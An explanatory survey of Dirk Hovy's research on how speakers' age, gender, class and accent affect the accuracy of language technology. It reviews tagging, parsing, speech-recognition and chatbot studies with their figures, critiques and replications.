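# Dirk Hovy's research on demographic factors and fairness in language technology

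## Hovy's argument that language technology assumes one kind of speaker

Dirk Hovy is a computer scientist at Bocconi University in Milan who studies how people's social backgrounds show in their language and what this means for software that processes it. Researchers in his field, natural language processing (NLP), build software that analyses or produces human language, including translation systems, search engines, chatbots and filters for abusive posts. Since 2015, Hovy has argued that this software treats everyone as if they spoke alike, and so works worse for some groups than for others. These groups differ in demographic factors, which are social attributes, such as age, gender or social class, that can affect how people use language.

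Hovy came to computing from linguistics. According to his *Curriculum Vitae*, he took a master's degree at Marburg University in 2006 with a thesis on urban language change, and worked as a student on digitising dialect maps and recordings. He describes it as a degree in sociolinguistics, the study of how language varies between social groups and situations. He then took a doctorate at the University of Southern California and spent five years at the University of Copenhagen. Todesco writes in *Dirk Hovy, the Scientist that Connects Demography and Linguistics* that Hovy began to ask in Copenhagen whether computers could learn to handle the effects of age and gender on language. He moved to Bocconi in 2018, heads its MilaNLP lab, and in 2020 won a European Research Council grant for INTEGRATOR, a project on the subject. MIT Press will publish his book on AI for general readers, *Not Like Us*,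 in March 2027.

### The premise from sociolinguistics

Hovy's argument builds on much older research. In *The Importance of Modeling Social Factors of Language*, Hovy and Yang (2021) cite the linguist William Labov, who showed in 1972 that how people pronounce the /r/ in phrases like "fourth floor" varies with their place in the social hierarchy. Vocabulary and grammar vary too, but speakers notice only some of this variation. Texans know that "howdy" marks them as Texan, but some vowel changes are heard only by speakers of the dialect, and some differences in word order are noticed only by researchers. Users who don't know that their grammar is unusual can hardly adjust it to suit a machine.

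In *Five sources of bias in natural language processing*, Hovy and Prabhumoye (2021) give the example "That was a sick performance!", which expresses praise if the speaker is a teenager and disgust if the speaker is an octogenarian. Human listeners use who is speaking to work out which is meant. Software that has learned only the octogenarian's usage will classify the teenager's compliment as a complaint.

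### From training text to unequal treatment

The argument begins with the text that models learn from. For decades, the standard material for English was a collection of *Wall Street Journal* articles from the 1980s and 1990s. Hovy and Prabhumoye describe the journalists who wrote such newswire as typically white, middle-aged, educated, upper-middle-class men. In 2021, developers still used this text to train many part-of-speech taggers, tools that label each word as a noun, verb, adjective and so on. Selection bias occurs when the people whose language is in the training data do not match the people a model is used on.

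This mismatch matters because not everyone writes like a financial journalist. In *The Social Impact of Natural Language Processing*, Hovy and Spruit (2016) trace the problem to the routine statistical assumption that training examples and later inputs are drawn independently from the same distribution. Developers who assume this have no reason to ask who wrote the text. When another group uses different words, or uses the same words differently, the patterns a model has learned become unreliable.

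NLP researchers had long known that models trained on news do badly on social media. The usual remedy is domain adaptation, further training that fits a model to one kind of text, such as customer reviews. In the abstract of a talk from his Copenhagen years, Hovy proposed that some of these cases "might actually require demographic adaptation". On this view, the language of people of different ages can differ as much as that of a blog and a newspaper.

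Errors should then affect some groups more than others, as Hovy and Anders Søgaard reported in 2015 for taggers, whose error rates varied with the writer's age. The people affected may never find out. Hovy and Prabhumoye point out that an outright failure is annoying enough to notice, but individual users can't tell that their output is somewhat worse because they don't see what others get.

The last step in Hovy's argument is that these errors put people at a disadvantage. Companies and public bodies use NLP in hiring, in detecting threats and abuse on social media, and in assessing mental health, so a misread text can count against the person who wrote it. In Bocconi University's *Dirk Hovy wins an ERC Starting Grant* (2020), Hovy also speaks of "uneven access to these vital technologies". This step is the least documented. Hovy and his co-authors support it mostly by listing uses and by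 analogy with other fields, such as ProPublica's investigation of software for predicting bail decisions. A few extra mislabelled adjectives do not by themselves keep anyone from getting a job. To show that such errors affect hiring, someone would have to trace them through a complete hiring system and see which applicants are rejected.

The first step also fits current technology less well, because a pretrained language model (one first trained on large amounts of general text, then adapted or prompted for particular tasks) learns from far more than one newspaper. Hovy and Prabhumoye addressed this in 2021, arguing that models trained on nearly the whole available internet are even more prone to absorb society's stereotypes. That may well be right, but stereotyping is a different problem from unequal accuracy, since a model can repeat stereotypes about women and still process women's writing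 as accurately as men's. Only new measurements can settle whether the wider training text has closed the old gaps in accuracy.

### Defining the problem and locating its causes

"Bias" covers a good deal in this literature, and Shah, Schwartz and Hovy (2019), in *Predictive Biases in Natural Language Processing Models*, tried to pin it down. Write Y for the correct answer, Ŷ for the model's prediction and A for some attribute of the person, such as age. The error is ε = |Y − Ŷ|. An error disparity exists when the distribution of errors differs between two values of the attribute:

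Q(ε | A = i) ≁ Q(ε | A = j)

A tagger shows an error disparity if it mislabels 4 in 100 words by writers over 45 and 7 in 100 by writers under 35, provided the samples are large enough to trust. Researchers may express the disparity in accuracy or in F1, a score from 0 to 100 that combines the share of a classifier's positive predictions that are correct with the share of true cases it finds.

Shah and colleagues also describe an outcome disparity, where the predictions themselves differ from an "ideal distribution" for a group. For instance, photo-captioning software over-predicts women in pictures with ovens and men in pictures with snowboards. Either disparity counts as predictive bias, but only relative to a particular use. The same tagger may be unbiased when used on the *Wall Street Journal* archive but biased when used on posts by nineteen-year-olds.

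They also sort biases by origin, arguing that researchers who treat symptoms keep rediscovering the same fault. One origin is selection bias, and another is the annotators, the people who label texts, for example as offensive or polite, to train or test a model. Annotators who do not know a community's norms can mark harmless banter as hate speech, and a model that learns from their labels will repeat the mistake even if the sample of authors was balanced. A third origin is word embeddings, lists of numbers that represent words and are learned from the contexts in which those words appear. If texts mention male doctors more often than female ones, the numbers for "doctor" will be closer to those for "he" than to those for "she".

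Models can also exaggerate imbalances in their data. Shah and colleagues cite a captioning data set in which 58% of the captions about a person in a kitchen mention women; standard models trained on it predicted women 63% of the time. This can happen even if no annotator or programmer is prejudiced. Hovy and Prabhumoye add a fifth origin to these four, the design of research itself. Researchers work on English because tools for English exist, then build more tools for English, which encourages more work on English.

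Distinguishing the sources of bias matters because they need different remedies. Adding text by young writers may reduce selection bias, but it will not help with annotators who misjudge that text. Hovy and Prabhumoye concede that even a representative sample becomes outdated because language keeps changing.

Hovy and Spruit had approached the subject by looking at its consequences. When they searched the main archive of NLP papers for "ethic*" in 2016, they got three results. They named several problems: exclusion, when a system works badly for people missing from its data; overgeneralisation, when a model acts on a false guess about someone; overexposure and underexposure, when research pays too much or too little attention to a group or language; and dual use, when a tool built for one purpose is used for a worse one. Overgeneralisation can be trivial, as when software congratulates a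 customer on her retirement on her thirtieth birthday, but they note that the same error rate is more serious when the model is guessing someone's religion or sexual orientation. As an example of dual use, a method for decoding slang can also help a censor. The linguist Emily Bender has credited the paper with raising awareness of these questions among researchers working on English.

By 2021 Hovy's argument concerned competence as well as fairness. Hovy and Yang contend that NLP focuses on what people say and cannot reach human-level performance while it neglects who says it, to whom and for what purpose. They list seven social factors: speaker, receiver, social relation, context, social norms, culture and ideology, and communicative goal. Some have little to do with demographics. For example, a request that suits a close friend may be too blunt for a company president, whatever the writer's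 age. In *Socially Aware Language Technologies*, Yang, Hovy and colleagues later applied this criticism to large language models, which they think still lack "social awareness".

### Two claims that can come apart

Hovy's argument includes two testable claims. The first is that accuracy differs between groups of speakers, and the second is that demographic-aware models, which use information about a person's group, do better than demographic-agnostic models, which do not. Hovy's 2015 experiments on text classification gave early support to the second claim, and Hovy and Yang wrote of "remarkable improvements" from even a minimum of social information. Models can receive this information as an extra input during training. Current language models can also receive it through sociodemographic prompting, which means telling the model a person's demographic profile and asking it to judge a text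 as that person would.

It is tempting to treat the second claim as the cure for the first, but either can hold without the other.

If a tagger trained only on text by middle-aged journalists is less accurate on text by teenagers, labeling a writer as sixteen will not close the gap, because nothing in the training data connects that age with any particular usage. Closing it requires training the tagger on text by teenagers. A label also adds nothing if the text already reveals the writer's age. Shah and colleagues list several remedies that give the model no information about the writer, including resampling the data and giving more weight to under-represented groups. One method they describe instead trains a model to ignore demographic signals, and its developers reported better performance across groups.

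A model might misread "sick" when young people use it and misread some other word equally often when older people use it. Its error rates would be the same for both groups, so there would be no disparity and the first claim would be false. The second claim would still be true, because giving the model the writer's age could correct both mistakes.

Even where both hold, the extra information might improve results most for the people the model already served best, which would raise average accuracy but widen the gap. Shah and colleagues write that considering author demographics improves classifiers, but only that this "could lead to" smaller error disparities. Keeping the claims separate also matters in practice, because demographic-aware systems need personal and sometimes legally protected data, and Hovy and Yang acknowledge the risk that such data will identify people. Better sampling avoids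 that risk if it can close the gap.

### Who is harmed, and why

Calling a gap in error rates unfair requires a further argument, and in *Language (Technology) is Power*, Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues (2020) criticise NLP researchers for seldom giving one. They surveyed 146 papers on "bias" in systems for written text and found that many do not specify which behaviour is harmful, to whom and why. About a third had no apparent moral motivation, and often only a concern with performance. Thirty papers cited allocational harm, the unfair distribution of things like jobs or credit, as a motive, but only four proposed a way to measure or reduce it. Blodgett and colleagues want researchers to take representational harm, such as demeaning a group or failing to recognise it, equally seriously as a harm in its own right.

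Some of this criticism applies directly to Hovy's work. Blodgett and colleagues' examples include four papers showing that NLP tools work less well on African-American English. Hovy co-wrote two of them, and Blodgett was lead author of the other two. Blodgett and colleagues object that these papers stop at the difference in performance. They argue that treating the variety as one more difficult domain leaves out the fact that schools, landlords and courts penalise people for speaking it. The criticism applies rather well to demographic adaptation, which begins by likening groups of people to types of text.

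The conceptual papers fare better, though unevenly. Blodgett and colleagues note that survey and framework papers often name who is harmed, and they place neither Hovy and Spruit nor Shah and colleagues among the papers with vague or unstated motives. Hovy and Spruit name the people harmed, saying that standard tools may be easier to use for white men from California than for women or people of Latino or Arab descent, and they explain that this is wrong because it reinforces existing inequality. They also worry that their own line of research could do harm, because if study after study reports that a group's language is hard to process, people may come to see the group as abnormal.

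Shah and colleagues leave more open. Their framework requires researchers to specify an ideal distribution but lets them choose it by their own criteria. For error disparity the ideal is always equal error, though they conclude that every model with errors will show disparities over some human attribute, which might be as innocuous as handedness. Equal error is therefore not enough as a moral standard, and researchers still need a reason from outside the mathematics to treat a gap by age or ethnicity as more important than a gap by handedness.

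Hovy's approach changed little in the two papers published in 2021, after the criticism from Blodgett and colleagues. Hovy and Prabhumoye summarise the criticism's recommendations fairly, then adopt the definition of bias from Shah and colleagues. Hovy and Yang give the criticism one sentence. Blodgett and colleagues had also asked researchers to work with the communities their systems affect, and to question who gets to decide what is built. Hovy and Prabhumoye partly address this by citing proposals for collaboration with Indigenous communities and noting that research groups often do not resemble the people who use their tools. But engineers can apply most of the remedies they list without consulting anyone else.

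## Measured differences in accuracy between groups of speakers

Hovy began measuring gaps in accuracy between groups of speakers in 2015 with part-of-speech taggers, and he and others have since tested parsers, speech recognisers and language models. The gaps are large for some accents and tiny for some age groups. Gaps between men and women do not consistently favour either group.

### Age and part-of-speech tagging

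For German taggers, the counterpart to the *Wall Street Journal* collection was a set of *Frankfurter Rundschau* articles from the early 1990s. In *Tagging Performance Correlates with Author Age*, Hovy and Søgaard (2015) noted that the average readers of the two newspapers were 55 and 47 years old, and suspected that taggers trained on such text would work better for older writers.

To find out, they took British and German customer reviews from the website Trustpilot, choosing reviewers whose age, gender and location they knew, and labelled the words in 600 sentences per language by hand. They compared reviewers under 35 with reviewers over 45. Each age group had as many women as men, and the reviews came from two regions per country, so neither a surplus of men nor a local dialect could easily pass for an effect of age. They also used two tagging programs, TreeTagger and CRF++, in case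 a gap was a quirk of one of them. The percentages of words tagged correctly were as follows:

| Language and tagger | Under 35 | Over 45 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| German, TreeTagger | 87.42 | 89.39 | 1.97 |
| German, CRF++ | 85.93 | 87.04 | 1.11 |
| German, average | 86.68 | 88.22 | 1.54 |
| English, TreeTagger | 87.92 | 88.26 | 0.34 |
| English, CRF++ | 88.23 | 88.40 | 0.17 |
| English, average | 88.08 | 88.33 | 0.25 |

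Both taggers did better on the older group in both languages, and three of the four differences were statistically significant.

The German taggers were 86.68% accurate on reviews by younger people, mislabelling about 133 of every 1,000 words, compared with 118 for older reviewers. The difference of 15 errors per 1,000 words is an increase of about 13%, or less than one extra error in a fifty-word review. In English, the taggers mislabelled 119 words per 1,000 for younger reviewers and 117 for older ones, an increase of about 2%.

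The evidence for an error disparity by age comes mainly from the German data, because the English result is weak. The English taggers' average accuracy differed more between British men and women (88.37 against 88.03) than between the two age groups. These taggers were also trained on American text, and Hovy and Søgaard acknowledge that this might have distorted the comparison. They think this unlikely because the English results "closely track" the German ones, but that phrase overstates the similarity. The English age gap is in the same direction but only a sixth of the size.

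The age bands are also coarse. Hovy and Søgaard chose them to get groups of equal size at least ten years apart, not because language changes at 35 or 45. They cite research suggesting that people use the most standard language between 30 and 55, because of pressure from work, and less standard language again after they retire. A band from 46 to 80 includes both workers and retirees, so the study could have missed a larger gap between, say, teenagers and fifty-year-olds.

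### Vocabulary or grammar

Unknown words caused tagging errors in both age groups but do not explain the gap between them. A tagger has to guess at any word missing from its training text, and the taggers made more errors in sentences with more unknown words. But the younger reviewers did not use unknown words more often than the older ones.

Hovy and Søgaard compared grammar rather than vocabulary by counting pairs of neighbouring part-of-speech tags. "Friendly staff", for example, is an adjective followed by a noun, and "they refunded" is a pronoun followed by a verb. They then calculated how far each age group's mix of pairs was from that of the *Wall Street Journal*, using Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. In English, the divergence was 0.0000324 for the younger group and 0.0000236 for the older. Younger reviewers used more pairs with verbs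 and particles, while older reviewers, like the newspaper's journalists, used more pairs built around nouns.

In German, the taggers often mislabelled verbs as nouns. One example is "Kann mich nicht beschweren" ("Can't complain"), where the writer drops the word for "I" and begins with the verb, which is unusual in a formal German statement. The verb is therefore capitalized, as all German nouns are.

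This shows that the age groups differ in grammar, but not that grammar caused the whole gap in accuracy. The two groups were far closer to each other than to the newspaper, with a divergence of only 0.00000186 between them. Younger reviewers' grammar also stood out less in German than in English, although the German gap in accuracy was six times as large. Other factors must have contributed, perhaps including the spelling mistakes and English loanwords that Hovy and Søgaard found among the German errors.

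In *Cross-lingual syntactic variation over age and gender*, also from 2015, Johannsen, Hovy and Søgaard removed the words from sentences in a wider range of languages and compared the remaining grammatical structures. According to Hovy and Søgaard's summary, whole structures correlated with age and gender, often in several languages, which makes the German and English patterns less likely to be accidents. This is evidence about how people write and doesn't show how well software handles the differences.

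### Gender in tagging and parsing

Hovy tested the effect of gender in 2019 with Garimella, Banea and colleagues, in *Women’s Syntactic Resilience and Men’s Grammatical Luck*. They identified the writers of the *Wall Street Journal* training articles and inferred each writer's gender from the first name, which left 886 articles by 96 women and 283 men. They trained the same program on three sets with equal numbers of sentences, one by women, one by men and one balanced. Then they tested it on tagging and on dependency parsing, which identifies grammatical relations between words, such as which noun is the subject of which verb.

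The tagging accuracies were:

| Training text | Tested on women's text | Tested on men's text |
|---|---|---|
| Women only | 95.90 | 95.03 |
| Men only | 95.47 | 96.08 |
| Balanced | 95.96 | 95.47 |

Balanced training data gave the best results on women's text, and men-only data gave the best results on men's. The pattern was the same for parsing. Garimella and colleagues concluded that women's writing benefits from mixed training text because it is more varied, and that men had "lucked out" because they wrote most of the newspaper.

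In these results, training the tagger on balanced data reversed the accuracy gap between women and men instead of removing it. When trained only on men's text, the tagger made about six more errors per 1,000 words on women's text than on men's. When trained on balanced data, it made about five more per 1,000 words on men's text.

In *Is there Gender Bias in Dependency Parsing?*, Go and Falenska (2024) failed to reproduce the parsing result. They repeated the experiment six times with different random starting points and tested the differences for significance, which the original paper had not done. This time, women-only data gave the best results on women's text and balanced data the best on men's, but many of the differences were not significant. They also did not find the original pattern with a second kind of parser or on a set of German articles.

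Go and Falenska also found a flaw in how Garimella and colleagues had balanced the data. The data had more sentences by men than by women, so the original team discarded some of the men's, matching sentences by length from the longest down. Men's sentences were on average 0.24 tokens (words and punctuation marks) shorter than women's in the full set, but 3.19 tokens longer after balancing. Longer sentences are harder to parse, which would explain why every parser in the new study scored worse on men's text.

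Go and Falenska's study is not an exact repeat, because the original program was obsolete and they had to rebuild it, but the flaw is in the data. They did not re-test tagging, where sentence length probably matters less. The original tagging results come from the same unbalanced set of sentences, though, so they deserve little weight until someone repeats that experiment too.

### Social class

Labov's work on the American /r/ was about class, but NLP researchers long ignored class. *Impoverished Language Technology* (Cercas Curry, Talat and Hovy, 2024) identifies only 20 NLP papers that mention socioeconomic status, most of which only reported their annotators' status.

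In *Classist Tools*, Cercas Curry, Attanasio and colleagues (2024) gathered 95,000 utterances from 19 films and television series. They used fiction because class is sensitive information and they knew of no suitable collection of language from real people whose class was recorded. They labelled each film or series by the class, race and region of its main characters. *The Sopranos*, for instance, counts as lower-class and white, and *The Crown* as upper-class and English.

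They ran three speech recognisers on the soundtracks and compared the output with the subtitles. The usual measure is the word error rate, the number of words the software gets wrong, leaves out or adds, as a percentage of the words spoken. In the American shows, error rates were lower for higher-class characters and for white characters, most clearly with Wav2Vec2, the oldest of the three. This fits Hovy's claim, but background noise could also explain some of the difference, since a crime drama shot on the street may have a noisier soundtrack than a studio sitcom.

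The second test used perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is according to a language model. Cercas Curry and colleagues calculated it with Llama 2, Mistral-7B and Zephyr-7B, 2023 models that newer ones have since replaced. They report that lower class is associated with higher perplexity. This held for Black characters in American shows, with perplexity of 329 for lower-class characters and 260 for middle- and upper-class ones. For white characters, perplexity fell from 275 in lower-class shows to 229 in middle-class shows and 206 in shows about the middle and upper classes, but it was highest in upper-class shows, at 302.

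The upper-class white American group consists of one series, the comedy *Arrested Development*, so its perplexity may reflect the show's jokes more than upper-class speech. Some figures that do fit the hypothesis also come from a single show. The perplexity of 206, for example, is based only on *Sex and the City*. Perplexity is also only indirect evidence about accuracy. Cercas Curry and colleagues rely on other research showing that models perform better on prompts with low perplexity.

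Cercas Curry and colleagues tested four popular grammar correctors. For most of them, the average amount of correction differed little by class, but the researchers report that the programs corrected lower-class characters more often. They describe this comparison as a count of corrected utterances. Lower-class American shows supplied 20,119 utterances and upper-class ones 8,561, so the count does not establish a higher rate unless the researchers adjusted for that difference. Individual corrections are more informative. For example, one program changed the line "So, I'm off the skag" in *Trainspotting*, where "skag" is Scottish slang for heroin, to "So, I'm off the grid".

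All of this speech is scripted. Writers and actors may exaggerate the marks of class, which would widen the gaps, or tone them down so that audiences can follow. Cercas Curry and colleagues also could not reliably separate the characters, so they scored each show as a whole. They expect that scoring characters individually would make the differences sharper. It may, but the number of shows would still be small.

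### Speech recognition with real voices

Recordings of real people avoid some of these problems. Attanasio, Savoldi and colleagues (2024), in *Twists, Humps, and Pebbles*, a team that included Hovy, tested two speech recognisers that were then among the best, OpenAI's Whisper and Meta's SeamlessM4T. They used two collections of people reading aloud in 19 languages and one of public speeches in 11 of them. They expressed the gender gap as a percentage of the error rate for men:

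gap = 100 × (error rate for women − error rate for men) / error rate for men

A positive result means the software worked worse for women. Gaps were common, but their direction varied by language and collection. On average, both recognisers were more accurate on women's speech in two of the three collections.

This is a problem for the simplest version of Hovy's argument. Women are under-represented in the recordings commonly used for training, so if selection bias were the only cause, there should be more errors for women nearly everywhere. Attanasio and colleagues could not check the actual training data because neither company had released information about the speakers' gender.

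The team looked for other explanations. Men and women differed in pitch in every language, and often in loudness and speed, but these differences were seldom associated with gaps in accuracy, and neither were the kinds of words people used. The team then trained a simple classifier to guess the speaker's gender from Whisper's internal representations of the sound. Across the 19 languages, the easier this was, the smaller women's disadvantage tended to be (a correlation of −0.65). This is a clue, but 19 data points from one model and one collection don't establish a cause.

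The results were worse for people who identified as neither male nor female. Whisper's error rate for them was 37% higher than for men in German, and SeamlessM4T's was 53% higher in Catalan. However, the samples ranged from 8 to 86 recordings per language, and Attanasio and colleagues call this part of the study exploratory.

Relative gaps can also mislead. A 10% gap is 0.2 percentage points if the error rate for men is 2%, and 2 points if it is 20%. Attanasio and colleagues suggest comparing how many recordings each group would have to discard. If a transcript becomes useless once more than 20% of its words are wrong, Whisper would fail on 40% of women's recordings in Arabic and half of men's, but would fail equally often for both groups in Dutch.

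The gaps between accents are much larger. In *Connecting the Dots*, Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues independently tested 16 speech recognisers released between 2021 and 2025 on eight sets of English recordings. In each set, they compared a standard accent, usually mainstream American, with the accent that had the highest average error rate. The average gap ranged from 9 percentage points between Irish and standard southern British English to 26 points between Vietnamese-accented English and mainstream American English.

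Metzger and colleagues found no significant decline in the gap between groups over the four years in six of the eight sets, although many developers expect such gaps to close as models grow. In one of the other two sets, the gap widened again with the latest releases and was back at its historical average with the newest model, from November 2025. Some releases did up to 65 points worse on a minority accent than earlier systems had.

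Metzger and colleagues picked the worst-served accent each time, so they measured the extreme case rather than the typical one. They also compared systems from different companies, some of which had aims other than accurate English. Still, this is the hardest to dismiss of all the accuracy gaps measured here, because 26 points means roughly one extra wrong word in every four, and no choice of method would make that negligible.

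### Chatbots and large language models

Researchers studying chatbots have often measured something other than accuracy. In *The AI Gap*, Bassignana, Cercas Curry and Hovy (2025) surveyed 1,000 people in Britain and the United States and collected 6,482 prompts they had given to chatbots. Participants placed themselves on a ten-rung ladder of social status, and the researchers counted the bottom three rungs as lower class and the top three as upper class.

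Upper-class participants used chatbots more often, and more for work and technical tasks. Their prompts were shorter, averaging 18.4 words against 27.0 for the lower class. They were also more abstract, averaging 2.57 on a scale from one (abstract) to five (concrete), against 2.66 for the lower class, a statistically significant but very small difference. Topics differed too. For example, a lower-class participant asked how to reduce debt, while an upper-class participant asked how long to invest for.

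In the paper's abstract, Bassignana and colleagues also link lower status with treating chatbots more like people, for example by saying "hello" and "thank you", but in the body they report that these differences were not significant.

The researchers did not measure the quality of the answers. They worry that people who write longer, more concrete prompts may get worse help, which would be an error disparity, but to test this they would have had to collect and grade the answers. The sample is also limited because all participants worked on an online survey platform and some may have had a chatbot invent their prompts.

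In *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025) compared how two models, Llama 3 and Qwen3, replied to different groups of users. They added a new question to the end of each of 8,011 real conversations between 1,396 people and various chatbots. The questions covered medicine, law, government benefits, politically charged facts and salaries, and the right answer was not supposed to depend on who was asking.

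In some of these areas, the models' answers differed significantly between Black and white users, or between women and men, on more than half of the questions. Chance alone would produce such a difference on about one question in twenty. For example, the models more often advised Black users than white users with the same symptoms to seek medical attention.

Kearney and colleagues checked whether the answers were consistent but did not check whether they were correct. If a yes-or-no question has one right answer and a model answers "yes" more often to women than to men, it must be right more often for one gender on that question. But which gender gets more correct answers can vary by question, so overall accuracy could still be equal for women and men.

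Two features of the design complicate the result. For medicine and law, the team picked the questions on which each model was least certain, where small influences are most likely to change the answer. The earlier conversations also differed in both subject and style, so the models may have responded to what people discussed as well as how they wrote. On accuracy, Kearney and colleagues cite earlier studies in which language models performed worse on African American English than on standard American English, or showed consistent bias, in tasks that included detecting hate speech and mathematical reasoning.

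A model's judgement of the speaker is separate from its accuracy. *Could the way you write affect how AI judges you?* (Dalhousie News, 2026) describes an experiment by Chowdhury Mohammad Abdullah and Rita Orji, computer scientists at Dalhousie University in Canada. They wrote 260 groups of sentences with the same meaning in standard American English, African American English, standard Nigerian English and Nigerian Pidgin. They had ten language models judge the writer as a possible tenant, neighbour or roommate, and measured how strongly each model associated the writer with words such as "trustworthy" or "shady". The models associated different varieties with different stereotypes.

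## Experiments that give models demographic information

Hovy's main evidence that information about the writer improves accuracy comes from Trustpilot, the review website that was also the source of the text for his tagging study. Its users give businesses star ratings and written reviews, and they can state their gender and year of birth in a profile. *Demographic Factors Improve Classification Performance* (2015) uses data from about 3.8 million users in Britain, France, Denmark, the United States and Germany.

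Few users gave their age, from 3% in France to 23% in Denmark. Gender was available for 47% of Germans and 87% of Danes, including some whose gender Hovy guessed. When a user had not stated a gender, Hovy guessed it from the first name if one gender accounted for 95% of the name's uses in that language and he had at least three examples. With this rule, he could not classify users by names that men and women share, or identify anyone who is neither. Wrong guesses would blur the difference between the groups, so they are more likely to hide an effect of gender than to create one.

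### Separate models for separate groups

Hovy split the reviews by gender, and separately by age into writers under 35 and over 45. He trained separate word embeddings on each group's reviews, so a word that men and women use differently could have a different embedding in each set. He trained a third set on an equal mix of both groups' reviews. All three collections of reviews were the same size, because embeddings depend heavily on the amount of text.

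He then reduced each review to 500 numbers. Each word's embedding has 100 numbers, and for each of those 100 positions he took the minimum, the maximum, the mean, and the values one standard deviation above and below the mean across the review. He used these numbers to train a logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier, to predict the review's label. In the demographic-aware version, he trained and tested one classifier on women's reviews and another on men's. In the demographic-agnostic version, he trained a single classifier on the mixture and tested it on both groups.

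The classifiers had three tasks: to classify a review as negative, neutral or positive (one, three or five stars), to identify the type of business, and to predict the writer's age group or gender. For the last task, the aware classifiers used gender to help predict age, and vice versa.

Women and older users gave more positive ratings, and men most often reviewed computer shops while women most often reviewed pet shops. A classifier could exploit these habits without learning anything about language. Hovy therefore used equal numbers of negative, neutral and positive reviews, and gave both groups the same number of reviews on each of five topics. These are the average F1 scores across four languages, with British and American English counted separately:

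| Information and task | Agnostic | Aware | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender, for sentiment | 61.92 | 62.16 | 0.24 |
| Gender, for topic | 55.95 | 56.43 | 0.48 |
| Gender, for predicting age | 59.15 | 59.53 | 0.38 |
| Age, for sentiment | 55.89 | 56.44 | 0.55 |
| Age, for topic | 53.22 | 53.26 | 0.04 |
| Age, for predicting gender | 57.05 | 57.59 | 0.54 |

The aware models did better on average in every task, but even the largest average gain amounts to very roughly one more correct review in 200. Hovy calls the improvements "small, but consistent", which describes the averages better than the results for individual languages. The aware model scored higher in 23 of the 30 comparisons, significantly so in 8, but it scored lower in four of the six French ones. The agnostic model scored significantly higher only once, on German topics by age, with 56.91 against 55.41. That was narrowly the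 largest difference in either direction in the experiment.

Age information raised scores by about 0.38 points on average, and gender information by about 0.37. These averages don't support Hovy's inference that age matters less than gender, or his suggestion that older and younger people write more alike than men and women do. Scores were mostly lower in the age experiments, but this was true of models both with and without age information. A likelier reason for the lower scores is that so few users gave their age, which left Hovy about a fifth as many sentences for training the embeddings.

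He scored both groups together, so the experiment cannot show whether the extra information narrowed any gap between them.

### Repeating the test with pretrained models

The 2015 classifiers were trained only on Trustpilot reviews. A pretrained language model has been trained on far more text, so the group labels may give it no new information. Hung, Lauscher and colleagues, including Hovy, repeated the test on the same collection of reviews in *Can Demographic Factors Improve Text Classification?* (2022). Hovy's INTEGRATOR grant paid for part of the work.

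They began with multilingual BERT, a model that covers 104 languages, and trained it further on the reviews with two aims at once. The model had to guess words that the researchers had hidden, about 15% of the text, and it had to guess the writer's gender or age group. The idea was that a model practising both would learn to connect wording with groups. The combined quantity that training tries to minimise is

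L = ½(e^(−η₁)L₁ + η₁) + ½(e^(−η₂)L₂ + η₂)

where L₁ is the error on hidden words, L₂ is the error on groups, and each η is the model's estimate of how uncertain that task is. A larger η gives a task less weight. Adding η at the end of each bracket stops the model from cheating by declaring both tasks hopelessly uncertain.

The researchers then trained the models on sentiment and topics. Further training on reviews with gender labels raised sentiment F1 from 67.0 to as much as 68.6, and the same training without labels raised it to 68.0. Most of the improvement therefore came from training on reviews, which is ordinary domain adaptation.

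Language was another possible explanation. A model that divides its capacity among 104 languages knows each of them less well than a specialist does, so a large helping of Danish reviews may simply improve its Danish. Hung and colleagues therefore ran the test again with models built for a single language. The average F1 scores were:

| Further training | Gender: sentiment | Gender: topic | Age: sentiment | Age: topic |
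|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.5 | 62.8 | 61.2 | 59.9 |
| Reviews without labels | 68.7 | 63.0 | 62.9 | 60.9 |
| With labels, guessing the group from hidden words | 69.2 | 63.2 | 61.8 | 60.4 |
| With labels, guessing the group from the whole review | 69.3 | 63.0 | 62.4 | 60.5 |

Age labels now made results worse. The model that predicted age from hidden words scored 61.8 on sentiment, compared with 62.9 for the same training without labels. Gender labels still raised scores by about half a point on sentiment and almost nothing on topics, but neither difference was statistically significant.

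As a check, the team replaced the reviews used for further training with English social media posts and blogs. If the labels had taught the models something general about how women and men write, it should still have helped after the change. Instead, the models trained with gender labels lost more than those trained without them, dropping 1.0 point against 0.8 on sentiment and 0.6 against 0.2 on topics.

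Hung and colleagues conclude that the gains did not come from demographic knowledge, although their regression analysis of all the results still favoured gender training over age training. This casts serious doubt on the 2015 finding, but the two experiments used demographic information differently. Hovy used the writer's group to choose a classifier for each review, whereas Hung and colleagues tried to build knowledge of the groups into the model, which then processed each review without information about who had written it. Even if a model has learned that teenagers use "sick" as praise, it may still need information about the writer's age to interpret the word in a particular review.

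### From the writer to the annotator

Each review has a fixed star rating, but whether a comment is toxic or an email polite depends on the reader, and annotators often disagree. Researchers have usually settled such disagreements by majority vote, which discards minority views. Many now try to predict each annotator's label instead, using demographic information about that annotator. A model that does this well may still misunderstand the person who wrote the text. Hovy's 2015 experiments used demographic information about the writer.

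Demographic information may help models because groups differ on average in what they find toxic. But a group's average is a poor guide to any one member's view, and inferring an individual's view from it is known as the ecological fallacy. *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues, 2023), another paper Hovy co-authored, tested how much group membership adds to a model of individual annotators.

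They used 111,780 toxicity labels from 5,002 American annotators on comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan. Their baseline was a pretrained model with a separate final layer for each annotator, trained on that person's labels. They then added a layer shared by everyone in the same demographic group, such as women or people aged 25 to 34. As a control, they shuffled annotators among the groups at random, because extra layers might improve the model even if the groups were meaningless.

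Models given annotators' real demographic groups did no better than models given random groups. For female annotators, F1 was 62.23 for the baseline, 62.25 with real gender groups and 62.41 with shuffled groups. For male annotators, the figures were 68.00, 67.66 and 67.63. No difference was significant for any group by gender, age, education or sexual orientation. But the baseline already had about 22 labels per annotator, and these may contain most of the information that group membership could add. The study also tested one attribute at a time, so it could have missed effects of combinations such as age with education.

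Two years later, Hovy and his co-authors tested combinations of demographic attributes in *Beyond Demographics* (Orlikowski, Pei et al., 2025). They assembled 147,297 ratings in which 2,614 annotators judged how intimate, offensive, polite, safe or positive texts were. They fine-tuned Llama 3, an open model from Meta, to predict each rating from the text alone, from the text with the annotator's age, gender, race and education, or from the text with an arbitrary ID number for the annotator.

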